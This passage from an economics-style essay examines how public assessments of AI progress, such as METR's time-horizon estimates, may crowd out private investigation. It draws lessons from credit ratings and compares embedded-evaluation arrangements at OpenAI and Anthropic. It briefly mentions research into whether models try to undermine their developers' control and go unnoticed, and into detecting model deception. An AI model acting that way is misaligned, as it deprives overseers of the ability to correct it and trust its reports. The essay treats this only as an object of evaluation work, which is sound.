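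Regulations also gave ratings a value beyond the information in them. American regulators restricted banks' purchases of low-rated bonds from the 1930s, and from 1975 they used the ratings of approved agencies to set how much capital brokers needed. In 2003 they approved a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that after the approval, a company whose DBRS rating was one notch better than its other ratings could borrow at an interest rate about 0.39 percentage points lower. Investors could already see DBRS's ratings before the approval, so most of the change probably came from the ratings' new legal status.

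It is much harder to show that investors checked less. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), Adelino reasoned that investors who did their own research would demand higher yields on mortgage securities that were likely to fail. Yields predicted later trouble among lower-rated securities, but not among those rated triple-A, so triple-A buyers seem to have known little beyond the rating. But crowding out requires a fall in research, and these buyers may never have known more.

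Investors didn't fully trust the ratings either. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. Large issuers brought the agencies more business, and the securities they issued later lost more value. Some buyers apparently suspected that ratings favoured big clients and, like the distrustful ministry, adjusted for it, but these buyers didn't adjust enough.

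Unlike the rating agencies, METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and no regulation makes a bank consult its time horizons before lending to an AI company. But a bond eventually pays or defaults, which exposes a bad rating within a few years. METR's estimate for Anthropic may never be tested this way, so a slanted estimate could go undetected for longer than an inflated rating did.

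### What changed after the crisis

The main reforms were meant to make investors and regulators rely less on ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2010, gave federal agencies a year to find the rules that depended on credit ratings and replace the ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles with the same aim. Under these principles, authorities should remove or replace references to ratings wherever possible, and banks and large investors should make their own credit assessments. Neither reform stopped issuers from paying for ratings.

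The rules on ratings changed more than the use of ratings did. The board's 2014 review found that progress was uneven, mainly because good alternatives were lacking. Investment funds also kept using ratings by choice. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner found that bond funds wrote ratings into their investment rules no less often after the crisis than before. The three-step model would predict this, because removing a requirement to use ratings doesn't make private research cheaper.

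Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue and punish the agencies, which amounts to a higher *F* in the capture formula. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate as a result. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. An AI monitor punished only for understating progress might likewise protect itself by overstating it.

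Replacing ratings could weaken safeguards too. In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities. They used loss estimates from outside firms instead and no longer required a buffer against unexpected losses. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

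Private assessors also have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from a particular answer. In 2007, German banks got permission to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that these banks systematically understated the risk of their loans, and did so more when they had more to gain. Developers would face the same temptation if governments used the developers' own measurements of progress to set limits on AI training.

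## Ways to publish assessments and keep others investigating

A monitor could keep others investigating by publishing worse assessments, and some economic theory comes close to supporting this. The monitor can also make private investigation cheaper, or stop people from trusting its assessments more than is justified.

### Sharing data and code

Publishing data and code, as METR does, lowers *c*, the cost of private precision. Suppose this lowers *c* from 0.01 to 0.0064 in the running example, with α = 0.5 and an assessment with a precision of 4. Then β/√c rises from 10 to 12.5, and each actor buys 15 units of private precision instead of 10 while spending slightly less in total, 0.096 instead of 0.100.

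But outsiders who examine the data may find mistakes for the monitor to correct. Corrections improve the assessment, and a better assessment crowds out private investigation. The last column of the table compares how strongly actors respond to an error in the assessment with how strongly they would respond to a real change of the same size.

| *c* | Public precision τy | Private precision τx | Total precision | Response to an error |
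|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| 0.0064 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 32% |
| 0.0064 | 6.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 52% |
| 0.0064 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 72% |

Publishing the data therefore increases private investigation only if it raises τy by less than 2.5, the amount by which β/√c rises. In the bottom row, actors know no more than before, and a mistake by the monitor affects them much more.

The formula also assumes that private findings have independent errors, which isn't true of findings based on the monitor's own data. This makes software and instructions that help outsiders collect new data more useful. In a related point about METR's work at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

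The main drawback of openness is that AI models may learn published tasks during training. METR keeps some tasks private, which protects them but stops outsiders from checking them. A less risky kind of openness is to show readers which conclusions they could check. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

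### Collecting estimates before publication

A monitor can also ask forecasters, banks and academics for their estimates before it publishes its own. Suppose that α = 0 and τθ = 1, the assessment has a precision of 4, and ten forecasters each have private information with a precision of 5. Each forecaster is more accurate after reading the assessment, with an expected squared error of 0.10 instead of 0.17. But the average of the ten estimates is more accurate if the monitor collects them before publishing, with an expected squared error of 0.042 instead of 0.055, because the early estimates don't share the assessment's error.

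The timing of an assessment doesn't by itself make anyone investigate more, because actors cut back as soon as they expect one. The monitor would have to reward accurate early estimates. With *c* = 0.01 and β = 1, each forecaster buys 5 units without this reward. If the reward were set so that a forecaster lost about half as much from an error in its early estimate as from the same error in its final decision, the forecaster would buy 9 units, as many as without the monitor.

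Deciding who was right is difficult and may take years. A monitor that scored early estimates against its own assessment would reward people for predicting that assessment.

Some forecasters, such as Ryan Greenblatt, already publish their expectations. A survey could collect estimates from people who don't publish theirs, and close before each assessment appears.

### Honest error ranges

An honest error range changes how precise people *believe* the assessment to be. In the earlier example of misplaced trust, it would have led actors to acquire 12 units of private precision instead of none.

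Error ranges are easy to publish, though they make for duller headlines. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices of method. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post, so readers can't be sure it included every doubt METR had.

A monitor can also help by explaining how much a company has removed. In its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR said the redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers had less reason to discount that report than METR's heavily redacted November assessment.

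Even an honest range can fail to keep others investigating, because people in experiments respond too little to differences in precision. Many ranges also cover only the errors a monitor knows how to calculate. If a monitor exaggerated its uncertainty to encourage investigation, users who found out would have reason to ignore its next range.

### More than one monitor

In the three-step model, adding a second monitor makes crowding out worse. Two assessments with independent errors and a precision of 4 each are as informative as one with a precision of 8. With α = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01, each actor then acquires 2 units of private precision instead of 10, and its total precision falls from 15 to 11.

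A second monitor does help users who can't afford to investigate. The small state in an earlier example, for which a unit of precision costs 0.25, buys none when one monitor publishes. Adding a second raises its total precision from 5 to 9, and if one of the two assessments proves worthless, the state still has the other. Monitors may also catch each other's mistakes, which is hard for a bank without access to developers.

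If both monitors use the same data and methods, the second adds almost nothing. Suppose their errors are identical but users think the errors are independent. With α = 0.5, each user buys 2 units and has a total precision of 7, but believes the total is 11.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose different arrangements in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic gave one organisation, METR, much fuller access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said in October that it was in early discussions with others.

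OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different things. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards models for successful behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

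So OpenAI has four assessors, but two of them rarely examine the same question. Their first assessments concern safety, not the speed of progress, so they won't provide a second opinion on METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR also works at both companies, which makes comparisons easier but means that a flaw in its methods could affect its assessments of both.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Apollo's come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's account and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

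| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
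| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

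OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have still improved. In 2025, the company reviewed and approved what assessors published, to protect confidential information and check accuracy (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's new principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it could make a measurement of progress out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80% in three months.

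Giving assessors better access to AI developers should cause little crowding out among outsiders, because a bank that can't enter OpenAI has no investigation inside the company to give up. The developer's own investigations are more at risk, since its managers could leave difficult questions to the assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessment may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

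### Telling people less

A monitor could also publish a vaguer assessment. With α = 0.5, lowering the assessment's precision from 4 to 2 raises each actor's private precision from 10 to 14 and its total precision from 15 to 17. But total precision falls from 5 to 3 for the small state that can't afford to investigate.

Ui worked out when a public body should publish everything it knows, part of it or nothing. A more precise public assessment makes the average action vary more, and the answer depends partly on whether society gains or loses overall from that variation. If society gains, the body should publish the most precise assessment it can or, in some cases, nothing. Publishing part of what it knows can be best only if society loses.

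With a constant unit cost, the in-between assessment is just precise enough to end private investigation (a precision of 9 in the running example). It is meant to limit how strongly people react, not to keep them investigating. With a rising marginal cost, the best in-between assessment leaves some private investigation in place.

Another proposal is to give a precise assessment to only part of the audience. If α = 0 and the assessment has a precision of 4, each actor buys 5 units of private precision when everyone sees it. When only half of them see it, the other half buy 9 units each, which raises the average to 7. But every actor still has a total precision of 10, so nobody is better informed. Each excluded actor also spends 0.04 more.

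*Welfare fragmented information effects* (Trabelsi, 2024) reviews Cornand and Heinemann's 2008 proposal to share information with only some people. Trabelsi and Hichri (2021) argued that this encourages people to use private information but is unfair to those left out. It is also hard to exclude people in practice, unless something such as a price leads some to stay out. A secret METR chart would be valuable to any trader who could get hold of it, so it probably wouldn't stay secret for long.

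Trabelsi's paper develops a 2007 proposal by Morris and Shin, in which a central bank divides its audience into groups and gives each group a different signal, much as its officials might give speeches to different audiences. This *fragmented information* reduces people's reliance on any signal that everyone sees. Trabelsi found that fragmented information can be better than a vague public announcement if the separate signals are precise enough.

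Suppose a monitor makes five independent measurements, each with a precision of 4, and gives one to each of five equal groups. The error averaged across the groups has a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.25 if everyone had received the same measurement. But the monitor could instead combine all five into one published assessment with a precision of 20, whose error would also have a variance of 0.05. Splitting up the measurements leaves each user much less well informed than the combined assessment would, and groups that shared their measurements would undo the split.

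*Public Communication and Information Acquisition* (Chahrour, 2013) instead considers how many signals a central bank should publish. Reading a signal takes effort, and people can't choose which ones they read. If everyone reads two signals, each signal reaches half the audience when the bank publishes four, but only a fifth when it publishes ten. Signals with fewer readers are a worse guide to what others know, so people who want to match each other may read fewer of them, which makes each one even less useful.

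Chahrour found that the best number of signals is smaller than the number people would be willing to read, but that each signal should be as precise as possible. Chahrour gives an example from April 2012, when the US Federal Reserve's policy committee forecast exceptionally low interest rates until at least late 2014. The committee also published 17 individual forecasts by its members, and only four of those forecasts showed rates at zero by then.

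A monitor could apply this by publishing one clear estimate instead of a dozen competing ones. But METR's users can choose what to read, and they know that most others will look at the time-horizon chart. Chahrour's result also concerns how much public information people read. The model gives them a fixed amount of private information for free, so it doesn't show that publishing fewer signals would lead them to do more research of their own.

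### Paying for investigation or requiring it

A government or donor can subsidize private investigation. In the running example with α = 0.5 and an assessment with a precision of 4, a subsidy of about 49% of the unit cost would raise private precision from 10 units to 18, the amount actors bought without a monitor. A legal minimum of 18 units would have the same effect, but each actor would pay 0.18 for its investigation instead of 0.10. The minimum would not need to change if the assessment improved, whereas the subsidy would have to increase.

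Both policies could increase spending without adding precision. For example, a bank might meet its obligation by hiring a consultant to repackage METR's chart. Officials can check invoices more easily than they can check whether anyone learned something new.

Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, show why such checks matter. They model a market in which traders pay for research and place orders that depend on the price. Good research makes the price more informative for others, but errors in the research move the price and lead other traders to buy too much or too little. The best policy subsidises research when the benefit to others is the stronger effect and taxes it when the harm is stronger.

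A tax or subsidy that depends only on prices and on each trader's own trades almost never gets both research and trading right, because traders use some of the same sources and so share some errors. If all their errors were independent, correcting how they trade would be enough. Investors who all study METR's chart share some errors, so they are in the harder case.

A government that can verify spending on research can solve the problem with a separate tax or subsidy on that spending. If it can't, it can make each trader's tax rate depend on the total volume of trade. Traders then have to forecast that total to estimate their tax rate, and this need to forecast changes how much their research is worth to them. A tax proportional to the value of each transaction doesn't help, and its best rate is zero.

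The result applies to markets, and a ministry's research doesn't move a price. But the result suggests that a programme supporting independent AI research should require records of new tests, and that more research by investors isn't always worth subsidising.

Developers have started to pay for outside evaluation. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic also acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has its own interest in how people see the technology. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and that payment never depended on their results. An assessor that hopes for another contract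 could still have a reason to be lenient.

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. For example, Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

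The US Congress has not passed a similar law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

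The Illinois audits will guarantee some scrutiny of developers' own models, but crowding out is least likely there. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the audits could also recreate the conflict of interest that affected credit ratings. Government evaluators inside companies would do more to offset crowding out because they would give officials their own evidence. Neither measure would require banks to test AI models before lending to the companies that build them.
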